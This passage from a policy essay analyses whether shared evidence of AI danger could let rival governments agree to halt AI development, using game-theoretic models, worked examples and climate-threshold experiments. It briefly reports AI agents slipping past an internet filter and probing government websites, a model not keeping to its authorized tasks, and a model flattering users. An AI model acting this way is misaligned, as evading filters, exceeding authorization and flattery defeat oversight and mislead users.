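OpenAI's next pause was broader. In late September, according to the Press Trust of India, it said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. It set no date for resuming and said it would wait until it was confident in additional safeguards. An open-ended halt sets a company back more than a two-week one, and an unworried company would be much less likely to choose it. The pause also roughly indicates where OpenAI placed the threshold, since it had evidently decided that its existing safeguards were inadequate for the systems it was training. But the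 pause was less useful as a signal because news agencies disagreed about what had prompted it. The Press Trust of India pointed to an agent that had slipped past an internet filter on September 20, while the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed government websites during the summer.

A few days later, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably keep to its authorized tasks in internal tests. Giving up a release on that scale probably cost OpenAI a good deal of revenue, though less than if it had had no other model to sell. A rival cannot easily tell whether a model was shelved because it was dangerous or because it was disappointing, and a company would prefer to give the first reason. The company can also still use an unreleased model internally, and the government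 can ask for access to it, so a rival that fears American power may take little comfort from the decision.

Jacob Coxon's decision to leave Anthropic in September may have been a clearer signal than any of these. He warned publicly that people who build advanced AI seriously believe it could kill humanity by the end of the decade. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, which means he gave up shares. That loss makes it easier to believe he is sincere, though he could still be wrong about where the threshold lies.

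### What a company's pause reveals about its government

A rival government wants to learn from a pause how dangerous AI is and whether the other state would join a halt. A company's pause may help with the first question, because AI companies run the tests and see the results before anyone else, but it is little evidence of what the state would do. While OpenAI was pausing its training, Trump was ruling out a slowdown. An official in Beijing could reasonably infer that some American engineers were alarmed but their government was not.

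But that official should not read much into the government's calm. Ferguson notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates advanced AI, has a budget of only $10 million, and the review established in June is voluntary. The government may be calm because it found the evidence reassuring or because it has examined little of it. If officials had publicly gone through OpenAI's test results and still declined to slow down, their confidence would deserve more weight.

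One company's pause also does not bind its rivals. They can win its customers, and the government can give contracts to a company that is still working at full speed. The Insider reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed in September to work jointly on restraining the pace of development. If they slowed down together, each would lose less ground to the other two, so the pause would reveal less about how worried any one of them was. But the United States would give up more of its lead over China, which is the loss Beijing would care about. A pause enforced by the government would be even more convincing, because no American competitor could take advantage of it.

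The official Chinese responses reported in mid-September addressed Amodei's essay and the calls for a slowdown, so they do not show what Beijing thought of the pauses. If Alibaba stopped training its largest model, Washington would probably suspect that Chinese officials had approved or ordered the decision, because Chinese companies work closely with the regulators who write the standards. Washington would learn more about the Chinese state from such a pause than Beijing learns about the American one from a pause at OpenAI, but it would be less sure that anyone at Alibaba was afraid. Chinese developers also publish the weights of many of their models, the numbers that make a model work, and cannot take them back once others have copied them. If they began to keep their most capable models private and gave danger as the reason, they would be giving up a strategy that has won them users abroad,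 but American officials might still wonder whether the models were simply too valuable to share.

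## When agreement about the danger would not stop the race

Even if the two governments believed each other's warnings, compared their test results and agreed on an estimate of where the danger threshold lies, the race might continue because neither could trust the other to keep a promise to stop. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, and Roussel and colleagues report that most critics of a moratorium on superintelligence raise it as an objection. If it is the main cause of the race, sharing evidence of danger will achieve little by itself.

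### A promise that the stronger side will not keep

Suppose states A and B must divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. If they fight this year, the winner takes both prizes, and the war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A would win with probability 0.7 today, but B is about to overtake A in AI, and A's chance of winning will fall to 0.1 by next year. Both states know all of this.

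Fighting now is worth (0.7 × 2) − 0.1 = 1.3 to A. To prevent the war, B could offer A all of this year's prize. But next year B will expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from fighting, so it will concede no more than 0.2. A can expect at most 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 from peace, which is less than 1.3, so it attacks.

Another deal would be better for both than war. If A took all of this year's prize and 0.4 of next year's, A would get 1.4 instead of 1.3, and B would get 0.6 instead of 0.5. But once B is stronger, it can do better by breaking the deal than by handing over 0.4. A knows this, so it doesn't believe B's promise.

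The same objection applies to a joint halt in AI development. A state that secretly resumed work might become strong enough to ignore its rival's protests. Compensation is also a problem, because much of it would come later. If A stops early in return for most of the benefits of AI, it has to believe that B will still be sharing them in ten years.

### When the shift in power is a choice

In this example, B overtakes A automatically, as a country with a fast-growing economy might. But a government decides whether to build advanced AI. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro studied shifts in power that states choose to cause, and concluded that such shifts do not lead to war if the rival can see them coming.

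Suppose B can choose whether to start its AI project and A can see the choice. Starting the project would provoke a war that leaves B with 0.5, minus what it spent on the project. Without the project, A's chance of winning stays at 0.7, and B can expect a settlement worth between 0.5 and 0.7. B therefore does not start, and A has no reason to attack. If the project would shift power only slightly, B goes ahead and A tolerates it, because A would lose more from a war than from the shift.

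War becomes possible when B can work in secret. If A were sure that B was not building a system, B could surprise it with a finished one. If A were sure that B was building, it would attack, so B would not build. A therefore cannot be sure either way, so B sometimes builds and A sometimes attacks on suspicion, even when B has built nothing. Debs and Monteiro use the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as their example. They also find that as preventive attacks become more effective, they become more likely to hit states that were not arming.

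Preventive war in their model therefore requires both a commitment problem and private information. A attacks because it cannot trust B to be generous later, and B risks an attack because it may not be caught. Because the private information concerns B's capabilities, two governments could agree completely about the danger threshold and still fight over what one suspected the other of building.

Sarah Kreps makes a related argument in the Perry World House volume. She thinks the greatest risk comes from a long period before AGI in which states are unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) doubt that a state could hide a project as large as building superintelligence. They argue that a state can race without a serious risk of war only if it keeps the project secret, if its rivals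 do not understand what is at stake, or if its rivals expect to win. The last condition is a kind of mutual optimism, which in this case helps to prevent war.

### Why the size of the disaster can drop out

The bleakest account of a race between states that agree about the danger comes from Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two states are each able to deploy AGI. Whichever does so first pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe, and the states receive its value, V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise, both suffer a disaster that costs each of them D. The two payoffs are

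leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

A state deploys if it would rather lead than follow. The disaster term is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels, and leading is better whenever (1 − 2S)πV is greater than I.

Suppose the system is worth 100, costs 10 to deploy and has an even chance of being safe, and the follower gets nothing.

| | Disaster costs 200 | Disaster costs 2,000 |
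|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −60 | −960 |
| Let the rival deploy | −100 | −1,000 |
| Advantage of deploying first | 40 | 40 |

The state deploys in both cases, although it expects to lose heavily. Tan calls the range of system values for which this happens the "suicide region". When the disaster causes a loss of 200, the region runs from 20 to 220. When the loss is 2,000, it runs from 20 to 2,020, so a worse disaster makes the region wider.

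Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that holds back survives. With the same numbers, a state would risk a nuclear first strike only for a prize worth more than 220, and that threshold would rise if failure were worse.

Waiting is useless in the AGI race because the model assumes that the rival will certainly deploy. Tan defends this assumption by arguing that the race is already under way. If the rival instead deploys with probability r when the first state waits, waiting costs r(1 − π)D rather than (1 − π)D. When the disaster costs 200, the state deploys only if r is above 60 percent, and when it costs 2,000, only if r is above 96 percent. The size of the disaster therefore has no effect on the decision only when the state is certain that the rival will deploy anyway.

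Waiting could help a state even if it only delayed the rival's deployment, because Tan assumes that a system becomes safer with more research time. If the delay raised the chance of safety from 50 to 60 percent, a waiting state would expect to lose 800 from the larger disaster, compared with 960 if it deployed first.

The probability of disaster also matters in the original model, although the size of the disaster does not. If both states agreed that they were far past the danger threshold, with only a 5 percent chance that the system was safe, deploying first would bring an expected benefit of 5 at a cost of 10, so neither would deploy. If they agreed that they were at the threshold, with an even chance of losing control, they would still deploy in this example.

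For this reason, Tan seems to go too far in concluding that a limited AI disaster would do little to slow the race unless it led to new rules or payments. The two governments might learn from such a disaster that failure is more likely, as well as more damaging, than they had thought.

Tan considers one disagreement, in which each state thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's. This increases each state's incentive to deploy first by D, the loss from a disaster, times the difference between the two probabilities of safety. If a state gives its own system a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's a 50 percent chance, its incentive grows by 20 when D is 200 and by 200 when D is 2,000. Both states can't be right, so better information should correct at least one of them, which would remove the added incentive to hurry but not the original one.

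### How much trust a slowdown requires

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) starts earlier, when two countries are still choosing between a normal and an accelerated pace. In its model, one country is certain to develop AGI first. If either accelerates, both bear a shared cost, c, for the added risk.

Suppose coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20. Countries at the same pace are equally likely to come first, and a country at the normal pace has a 25 percent chance of beating one that accelerates. Each country's expected payoffs are as follows.

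| | Rival keeps the normal pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the normal pace | 60 | 40 − c |
| Accelerate | 80 − c | 60 − c |

If the rival accelerates, accelerating is better by 20 however large c is, which is the cancellation Tan describes. If the rival keeps the normal pace, accelerating is better only when c is less than 20.

When c is below 20, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither accelerated. When c is above 20, both accelerating and both holding back are stable outcomes, because each country does better by matching what the other does.

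The amount of trust required follows from the same table. If a country thinks its rival will keep the normal pace with probability q, it should do the same when q is greater than 20/c, where c is the shared cost. It must be more than 80 percent confident in its rival when c is 25, but only more than 20 percent confident when c is 100. Agreement that the danger is great can therefore partly substitute for trust, but it can't replace trust entirely, because if q is zero, no value of c is high enough.

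Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and see the risks and benefits in the same way, but their model can also show what happens when the countries differ. If one country thinks c is 10 and the other thinks it is 40, the first will accelerate whatever the second does, and the second, expecting this, will accelerate too. Persuading the first country that c is 40 would make a joint slowdown possible, but each country would still need to be at least 50 percent confident that the other will slow down.

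They also study a version in which AGI may arrive in any round and the countries earn returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. A country that expects many more rounds may keep to the normal pace to protect future cooperation, even when c is below 20. That incentive weakens as AGI seems closer. Two governments that agreed that the danger was moderate might therefore cooperate for years and then start racing as they approached AGI.

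Katzke and Futerman think the real situation is what they call a trust dilemma, which has the same two stable outcomes as the game above when c is more than 20. Advocates think a race is necessary because they assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But a system that could defeat a great power's armed forces would also be extremely dangerous to its maker if it escaped control, so the same assumption gives both states a strong reason to avoid the race.

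The argument assumes that governments are rational and understand the stakes, so the only thing left to correct is each government's expectation of what the other will do. In one example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead. A commitment by China that lowered the 20 percent chance to 5 percent would persuade the United States to stop.

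But suppose that American officials put the chance of losing control at 1 percent. By the same reasoning, they would go ahead unless they were more than 99 percent sure that China would hold back. Very few treaties inspire that much confidence. A state that seems extremely distrustful of its rival may therefore be acting on a low estimate of the danger.

### When restraint pays without trust

In both Tan's model and Abraham and colleagues' model, a state that expects its rival to race gains nothing by holding back. Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion because in their model a pause makes a catastrophe less likely even if the rival races.

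The model of the contest has four variables: the leader's head start, the advantage of winning, the cost of losing control, and uncertainty about what it would take to build superintelligence. In the model, the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent if a racing state wins and zero if a state that pauses wins. The 15 percent figure is a judgment based on expert surveys, including an older one that put the chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31 percent.

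When two equally matched states are in a winner-take-all race and uncertainty about the technology is low, the model's formulas imply that both race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If it is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, each state pauses if it trusts the other to pause. Above about 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races.

A pausing state in this model still has about an 18 percent chance of beating a racing one, and would then win safely. Its pause therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15 percent to about 12 percent. For a state that fears losing control enough, that reduction is worth more than its lost chance of victory. However, a state that had completely stopped work could not win at all, so the result seems to describe very careful development better than a full halt.

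Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs about the cost of lost control to future work, but their formulas suggest how such beliefs would matter. Suppose state A thinks losing control would be as bad as winning would be good, while state B thinks it would be five times as bad. A races whatever B does, so B races too. If A adopted B's estimate, both would pause as long as they trusted each other. If both thought losing control would be ten times as bad as winning would be good, they would pause even without trust. But if B adopted A's estimate, both would choose to race, even though they agreed about the cost of losing control.

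They argue that the cost governments perceive is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes in 2023 and 2024. That evidence is weaker now that the White House has chosen not to regulate AI.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Progress in safety research and institutions raises the safe level of capability at a steady rate. If the leading company exceeds that level, it creates a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. Because this danger threshold keeps rising, the companies can keep advancing below it instead of stopping at a fixed point.

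Whether two rival companies race or hold back depends on the effective hazard, a measure of how quickly disaster would come if both raced from the safe level. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed, α the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. When the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), permanent cooperation is impossible in the main analysis. When it is above (1 − g)α, racing by both companies is unstable, because the leader would gain by slowing down alone. Between the two limits, either racing or restraint can last.

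With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Both companies in the model know the risk. If they had instead believed the hazard was 0.3 and then learned it was 0.8, cooperation would become possible but not certain. If they learned it was 1.2, the leader would have a reason to slow down without waiting for a promise.

The model does not include the political difficulty of slowing down. In the model, a company that is ahead slows while the other races to catch up, and they move together only after that. A government that values being ahead for its own sake would find this hard to accept.

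Hidden progress makes restraint harder, since a company can build up a lead before its rival notices. With the discount rate of 3 and constant hazard used above, cooperation at a hazard of 0.6 survives only if each company discovers the other's progress within about 0.09 units of time, while at a hazard of 0.9 the limit is about 0.61. Companies that agree the danger is greater can therefore tolerate slower detection. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

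*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race to implement a risky technology when waiting allows further learning. In such a race, agreement between two states about the danger today might not be enough. They would also need similar views of what research can achieve, because a state that expects a year's delay to make AI much safer has a better reason to wait than one that expects to learn nothing.

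### If winning is worth less

All these models give the winner a large advantage, and several treat the loser as almost helpless. Fearon's chapter in the Perry World House volume counts against this, arguing that AI is unlikely to overcome nuclear deterrence. He argues that destroying a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike would be extremely complex, as would building a perfect defense against them, and that nobody could test either plan under real conditions. The defender could also use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from outside networks or deliver warheads in other ways. Even a state with a huge economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

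If he is right, the commitment problem is less severe. In the two-year example, A attacked because its chance of winning was about to fall to 0.1. If A's nuclear weapons kept that chance at 0.4, B would be willing to concede up to 0.5 of next year's prize. A could then rely on the promise of 0.4 that it previously had to ignore.

In the other models too, states are more willing to hold back when the winner gains less over the loser. In the example based on Abraham and colleagues, halving the gap between first and second place from 80 to 40 halves the danger needed to make a joint slowdown stable. In the example based on Roussel and colleagues, reducing the winner's advantage by 30 percent lowers from 1.6 to 0.8 the point at which equally matched states would pause together. In Tan's example, the state would no longer deploy if the follower could expect more than 40 percent of the system's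 value. Tan therefore proposes a treaty to share the winnings, though a winner strong enough to dominate its rival could also refuse to share them. Nuclear deterrence would give the loser some protection that did not depend on the winner's promise.

Fearon's argument is about military security, so it does not limit how much richer the winner might become. It also weakens one of Katzke and Futerman's reasons for restraint. If superintelligence cannot overcome nuclear deterrence, a rival has less cause to start a war to prevent its development. But governments may not share Fearon's view, even if he is right. Brundage warns in the same volume that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralizing its nuclear deterrent.

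### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations for the race imply different outcomes if the two rivals agreed on one estimate of the danger. Comparing those outcomes is useful only if the rivals agree that the threshold is near, because if they agree that it is far away, they will probably keep racing whatever the cause.

| Main obstacle to a halt | What should happen once both agree that the threshold is near |
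|---|---|
| Different estimates of the threshold | They find a stopping point and bargain over the division of benefits |
| Conflicting estimates of who would win, or of whether sabotage would work | They still demand more than there is to divide |
| Suspicion of secret work | They agree on where to stop but accuse each other of going further |
| A prize so large that cheating pays | They keep racing unless someone can enforce the halt |
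| Lack of trust, when neither gains by cheating | They may race or stop, and modest reassurance could make the difference |

Real governments are unlikely ever to share exactly the same estimate, but an observer can learn something from which offers they refuse. Suppose a mediator could offer a halt that neither side could break. A government that accepted this offer but rejected an unenforced version would have a commitment problem. One that rejected both would probably think the danger was far off, or that it could get more by racing or sabotage.

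Public statements only hint at how governments would respond. Trump said that the United States was not going to put on the brakes, but he did not add that it would if China did, which suggests that distrust of China is not his only reason. More than 1,300 people showed a different attitude by signing an open letter this year. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the letter urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development. The signatories already think that a slowdown may be necessary and are asking for the means to make one work.

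## Which information restores a stopping point

Rival governments could tell each other many things about their AI programs, and some of those things would make a halt harder to agree on. Four kinds of information are worth separating:

- danger evidence, meaning test results, incidents and research that bear on where the danger threshold lies
- capability positions, meaning how far each state's AI development has got, in itself and relative to its rival's
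- how well sabotage would work
- where each state would itself stop if there were no agreement.

The reruns below compare different kinds of information using the worked example, in which B's option to sabotage A's project left no acceptable stopping point. They use invented numbers for illustration and are not published results.

### The example with better information

A put the chance of disaster at the end of the race at 10 percent and B put it at 80 percent. B also expected far more from its saboteurs than A did. The table shows, for each stop, the sum of the smallest shares of the benefits that the two states would accept. Both can accept a stop if the sum is 100 percent or less. The first row gives the original sums, and each later row changes one thing the states believe.

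| What the states believe | Stop at 40 | Stop at 60 | Stop at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original beliefs | 107% | 116% | 191% |
| B adopts A's estimates of the danger | 150% | 109% | 92% |
| A adopts B's estimates of the danger | 19% | 53% | 138% |
| Both adopt the average of the two | 28% | 42% | 96% |
| Both think sabotage has a 90% chance of working | 73% | 93% | 174% |
| Both think sabotage has a 20% chance of working | 88% | 63% | 53% |
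| Both learn that A's chance of winning is 50%, not 60% | 89% | 104% | 182% |
| Both learn that A's chance of winning is 80% | 142% | 140% | 209% |
| Both know that A would stop at 80 without a deal | 110% | 119% | 197% |

If the two states come to agree about the danger, they can also agree on a stopping point, but which one depends on whose estimates change. If A adopts B's estimates, it fears the race and will stop at 40 or 60 on almost any terms. If B adopts A's, it no longer wants to attack, because racing is now worth 21 to it and sabotage only about 15. But B also has more to gain from the race than before, so the two can agree to stop only at 80. If both adopt estimates halfway between their own, all three stopping points become acceptable.

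None of this depends on which estimate is correct. If B's estimate was correct and A persuaded B otherwise, the two governments would stop together at a level with a 50 percent chance of disaster.

Agreement about sabotage also restores a stopping point, whichever estimate the two governments share. If both believed an attack had a 90 percent chance of succeeding, A would ask for less and would get between 55 and 81 percent of the benefits for halting at 40. If both believed the chance was 20 percent, B would accept almost any terms, and A would get at least 88 percent for the same halt. Each government therefore wants the other to be the one that changes its mind, and has reason to doubt the other's claims about its defenses or saboteurs.

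News about capability positions can make a stopping point easier or harder to agree on. In Fearon's model, news that A is stronger moves the bargaining range without shrinking it. In the example, however, raising A's chance of winning by ten percentage points raises A's reservation value by 7.2 and lowers B's by only 0.2. B expects the race to end badly whoever wins and plans to sabotage it anyway, so a stronger A leaves B only slightly worse off. A therefore demands more, while B will concede only slightly more. The stop at 40 becomes possible again if A's chance of winning is below about 56 percent, and the gap between the two sides widens as that chance rises above it.

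Telling B where A would stop on its own does not restore a stopping point here, although A's restraint would make the race safer. If A means to halt at 80 instead of going on to 100, B values the race at −39 instead of −77. B then asks for a slightly larger share, but it would still rather attack than race. B might also doubt that A would halt at 80, since by A's own estimates halting there is worth only about 36, while going on to 100 is worth 39.

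With other numbers, agreement on the danger alone or on sabotage alone might not restore a stopping point. The result for capability positions seems to depend less on the numbers chosen, because it requires only that the frightened state has already given up on most of what it could win.

### Capability positions when nobody is negotiating

Capability positions affect a race differently when the states have no prospect of an agreement. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states competing to build a dangerous military technology, such as a powerful AI system or a biological weapon. Each state has a research capability, x, which chance draws from a range that both know. It then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is k = x − s. State 1 wins with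 probability

e^(m·k1) / (e^(m·k1) + e^(m·k2)).

The quantity m is the race's decisiveness, or how much a small lead matters. When m is 0, each side is equally likely to win. A lead of 0.2 in performance gives the leader a 55 percent chance of winning when m is 1 and an 88 percent chance when m is 10.

The winner then uses the technology. With probability s it works, and otherwise a disaster strikes both states. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − η to the loser, where η is enmity, or how much a state minds losing. A disaster is worth 0 to both states.

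Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three settings: one where neither state knows even its own capability, one where each knows only its own, and one where both capabilities are public.

Ignorance is the safest of the three cases, or at least never less safe than private knowledge. A state that does not know whether it is ahead or behind cannot tell whether cutting corners would help, so it mostly doesn't. When each state knows only its own capability, strong states can be careful, while weak ones take risks to compensate.

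When capabilities are public and the race is perfectly decisive, meaning the better performer always wins, the leader's level of safety is the capability gap divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose η is 0.9. A leader that is ahead by only 0.09 chooses a safety level of 0.1, and disaster follows 90 percent of the time. With a lead of 0.45, the chance of disaster falls to 50 percent, and with a lead of 0.9 or more, the leader can be completely safe and still win. Revealing capabilities therefore makes the race more dangerous if the rivals turn out to be about equal, and less dangerous if one is well ahead.

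Decisiveness determines which effect is larger on average. An earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016) assumed a perfectly decisive race. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge of capabilities was riskier than private knowledge in that model when enmity was high. They reproduce this result for highly decisive races but find the reverse when luck plays a larger part. In their illustration, with η at 0.9, public knowledge is safer when m is below about 6 and riskier when it is above.

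They match the pattern to four historical cases:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' capabilities private | South Africa's nuclear program: low risk | Intercontinental missiles in the 1950s: high risk |
| Rivals' capabilities public | The space race: high risk | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The missile race shows how a bluff can backfire. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, hoping the United States would decide it could not catch up and give way. The American air force already believed the country was behind, and the United States built faster. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The satellite Sputnik, by contrast, was a genuine demonstration by a close rival, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa kept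 its bomb secret and did not start a race with its rivals.

These cases illustrate the model rather than test it. Each has other plausible explanations, and the model is about disasters in which a technology harms its own maker, which was hardly the risk in the missile and space races.

The atomic bomb is a closer parallel because people feared it might ignite the atmosphere. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries kept publishing their results. By 1942 the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what a bomb required. The United States then spent heavily on building one, eventually 0.4 percent of its national income in a year. Emery-Xu and colleagues read this as a rise in decisiveness. On that reading, it can be dangerous for rivals to learn how to build a technology even if they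 learn nothing about each other.

They also consider races in which the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too. This probably describes AI better, since people could lose control of a system in either country. Each state's own caution then protects it less. If both states contribute equally to the risk and η is 0.9, the level of safety they choose in the complete-ignorance setting falls by 45 percent, unless it was already at or near the maximum.

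This seems to contradict the rerun of the example, where news that the states were level restored a stopping point and news that A was far ahead put one further out of reach. But the states in the example are negotiating a halt, and a state that expects to win asks for more than its rival can give. In the model of technology races, the states cannot make agreements. Each sets its own level of safety as it races, and a comfortable leader can give up some speed for safety, while a state with a rival close behind cannot. Level rivals have a better chance of halting if they can bargain but are in the most dangerous kind of race if they cannot, so publishing capability positions is most useful when serious talks are under way.

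A large lead also makes the leader safer only if it sees a danger worth guarding against. In the model, both states know exactly how much risk remains at a given level of safety. But a leader that believes the threshold is far off, as A does, might use its lead to go further instead.

### Does a faster race clear things up?

Sarah Kreps's chapter in the Perry World House volume favors a quick and visible race, so that rivals have less time to misjudge each other. She is concerned mainly with where rivals stand in capability and where they draw their red lines. She starts from what the political scientist Robert Jervis called the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe because they cannot tell defense from preparation for an attack. Between 1945 and 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply unsure of each other and went through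 repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

She argues that AI makes this worse because outsiders cannot easily see the code, data and private computing clusters where progress happens. Private companies also do much of the most advanced work, on timetables that may not suit their governments.

She proposes moderate openness, in which rivals could see test results, the scale of training runs and the energy that data centers use, but not how the systems work. She also hopes that AGI would help by forecasting how a rival might react to a blockade or sanctions. She concedes that a state that opens up while its rival stays secret could be at a disadvantage.

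Miles Brundage's chapter in the same volume treats speed as the danger. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each say in their policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. Companies sometimes used to hold back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 they typically reported outside testing that lasted days or weeks. He grants that better procedures explain part of the change. But if they explained all of it, companies would be catching more problems before release, yet OpenAI still had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users.

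Kreps makes a better case for visibility than for speed. Companies can publish test results however fast they develop AI. A faster race would shorten the period of ambiguity, but it would also leave less time to collect evidence about the danger, and neither government can replace that evidence by watching its rival. The volume's editors suggest that competitive pressure may make states less open, in which case speed would undermine the transparency Kreps relies on. If two close rivals did watch each other's progress in a highly decisive race, they might cut back on safety, as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

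Kreps and Brundage also assume very different timetables. Kreps expected full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, which would leave rivals guessing for a long time. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is closer to the truth, the ambiguous period will be short anyway, and hurrying through it would gain little.

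### Experiments with a hidden threshold

Even if evidence of danger leads two governments to the same estimate of the threshold, that estimate may be vague. Experiments on climate cooperation suggest how much vagueness a group can tolerate. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 400 students play a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1. Each chip bought paid every member of the group €0.05, but if the group bought fewer than a certain number of chips, each player lost €15. Before buying, each player proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, but neither was binding.

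When the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight groups out of ten reached it. When they knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups reached the threshold. When the loss was certain but the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200, nine groups were certain to suffer the loss and the tenth had a 7 percent chance of escaping it. The average group bought about 77 chips, roughly half as many as when groups knew the threshold. Players also bought at least as many chips as they had pledged far less often, 18 percent of them compared with 98 percent when they knew the threshold.

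Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, compared narrower ranges, again with ten groups of ten players per range.

| Where the threshold could lie | Result |
|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | Eight groups avoided the loss |
| 145 to 155 | Four groups were certain to avoid it, and the other six had at least a 30% chance |
| 140 to 160 | No group had any chance of avoiding it |
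| 135 to 165 | No group had any chance of avoiding it |
| 100 to 200 | One group had a 7% chance of avoiding it |

Cooperation collapses as the range of possible thresholds widens from 10 chips to 20, and the paper's theory explains why. An expensive chip costs its buyer €1 and returns €0.05, a net cost of €0.95. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range W chips wide, one more chip lowers the chance of the €15 loss by 1/W, which is worth €15/W to the buyer. That covers the net cost only if W is no more than about 15.8. Beyond that width, each player does better by leaving the expensive chips to the others, even though the group would do best to reach the top of the range.

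In these games the players knew the range from the start and chose once, whereas governments learn about AI as they go. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) came closer to that situation in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. They had 240 people play in groups of six over ten rounds. Each player had $40 to spend on preventing a disaster that would take 90 percent of whatever money they had left. Some groups knew that prevention would cost $120 in total, while the rest knew only that it would cost between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the groups that didn't know the exact cost received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range to either $84–156 or $108–132.

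The wide warning did little, with four groups in ten contributing at least $120, compared with three in ten without a warning. After the narrow warning, seven in ten did, close to the nine in ten among groups that had known the figure all along. With so few groups, the difference between seven and three could be chance, but the narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, while contributions without a warning fell in the later rounds. A precise enough warning can thus keep cooperation from fading even if it comes late, though only two groups in ten paid the $132 that would have made them completely safe.

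All the players in these experiments saw the same range, so the experiments test shared uncertainty rather than disagreement. Nobody seems to have run a version in which half the players believe the threshold is near and half believe it is far. The experiments also involved six or ten players with small sums at stake, and two governments may find it easier to watch each other and to retaliate.

Still, these games point to a problem that the reruns of the example leave out. When A adopted B's estimates, two stops became acceptable, even though those estimates leave the threshold somewhere in a very wide range. The example assumes that a joint halt holds once the states have agreed on it, but the players in these games had only pledges. If two governments had to restrain themselves without enforcement, a shared but vague estimate might leave each tempted to go a little further, since one more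 step would add only slightly to the risk. Danger evidence would then have to narrow their estimates as well as bring them together.

### What can safely stay hidden

Some facts will stay secret however much the two governments exchange. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, examined which secrets make it impossible to guarantee peace. Models of bargaining tend to depend on details, such as who makes the first offer, so they used a result from economics called the revelation principle to avoid this problem. Any outcome that a negotiation can produce can also come from a simple procedure in which both sides report their secrets to a mediator and neither gains by lying. If no such procedure can guarantee peace, no negotiation can. They add the condition that either state may always reject the terms and fight.

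Suppose first that the states know each other's strength, but neither knows how much war would hurt the other. A mediator can then guarantee peace. If A would win with probability 0.6, the mediator proposes a 60–40 split. Each state prefers this to war, because war would hurt both of them, whether a little or a lot. The split can't depend on how resolute each state is, because if resolute states received more, reluctant ones would imitate them. A state can therefore gain from its resolve only by running some risk of war.

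Secrets about strength are a bigger obstacle. In the earlier case, a prize is worth 100, war costs each side 10, and A's chance of winning is 0.7 against a weak B and 0.3 against a strong one. A strong B expects 60 from war and will accept no less. Because a weak B can claim to be strong, a peaceful settlement has to give both types 60, which leaves 40 for A. If A thinks B is weak with probability q, A expects 20 + 40q from war. This is more than 40 when q is above one half, and then no procedure can guarantee peace.

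When A bargained alone, it risked war by making a tough demand whenever q was above one third. A mediator could therefore prevent war when q is between one third and one half, but not when q is higher. A third party with money could prevent war at higher values of q by adding to the prize. If q is 0.75, A expects 50 from war and a strong B expects 60, so adding 10 could satisfy both. Fey and Ramsay point out that when the losses from war are small, the necessary subsidy can approach the value of the whole prize.

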